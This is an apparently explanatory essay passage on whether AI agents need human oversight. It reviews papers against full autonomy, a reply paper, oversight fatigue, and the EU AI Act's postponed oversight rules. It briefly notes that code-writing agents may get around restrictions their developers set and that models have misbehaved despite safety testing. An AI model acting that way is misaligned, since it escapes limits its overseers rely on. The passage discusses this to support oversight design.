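Some researchers think that a person should always keep some control, however good agents become. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. The paper examines how handing over more control to agents affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. An agent that can create new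 code may get around restrictions that its developers never thought to strengthen.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit over partial autonomy and many foreseeable harms. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing several warning systems.

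The missile case is convincing because the possible loss was enormous and irreversible. It applies much less to an agent that repairs an invoice export on its own branch. The paper also compares benefits and risks in general terms without measuring either, so it can't show where the risks begin to outweigh the benefits. Its definition would still allow many of the agents in the earlier cases. Bun's agents, for example, wrote and ran code all night, but within limits that Sumner had set and could change.

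Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion but define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They answer the objection that people are a bottleneck by saying that removing people would leave them without a meaningful role and reduce their autonomy. That is a serious concern about society, but it doesn't address the backlog at a company with 31 changes waiting for review. They also consider the objection that developers already test and train their models for safety, and reply that models have misbehaved despite these measures. They leave the form of oversight to the people who build each system, so checking a sample of the work or requiring approval for risky steps could satisfy them.

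*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies directly to Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues. It accepts that the dangers are real but argues for agents that act only within the scope their users delegate, prove whom they represent, and have a legal duty to act in their users' interests. Because it defends only limited agents, the two sides differ mainly on whether such limits will hold. Advocates of full autonomy go further, claiming that it could offset human error or help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over systems that capable.

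If overseeing agents makes people worse at it, as the later paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggests, keeping a person in control is weaker protection than the earlier paper's missile example implies. Fatigue doesn't weaken limits enforced by software, so there is a stronger case for restricting what agents can do than for having someone approve their actions all day.

### What EU law requires

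The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's summary, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system does. They must also stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

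An agent that fixes ordinary business software would probably fall outside these areas, but one that hires people might fall within them. Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, advertised for baristas. A similar agent that chose between applicants in 2028 could well count as high-risk.

The duties in that summary don't include approving every action. Anthropic argues that a law requiring such approval would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether someone can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on tired reviewers supports its point about constant approvals.

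The requirement that a person be able to intervene is still hard to meet when an agent works overnight. If an agent rejected job applicants at 2 a.m. and emailed them immediately, nobody could override the decisions before they took effect. An agent that held the emails until a recruiter reviewed the decisions at 9 a.m. would be much easier to defend, provided the recruiter had the time and authority to change them.
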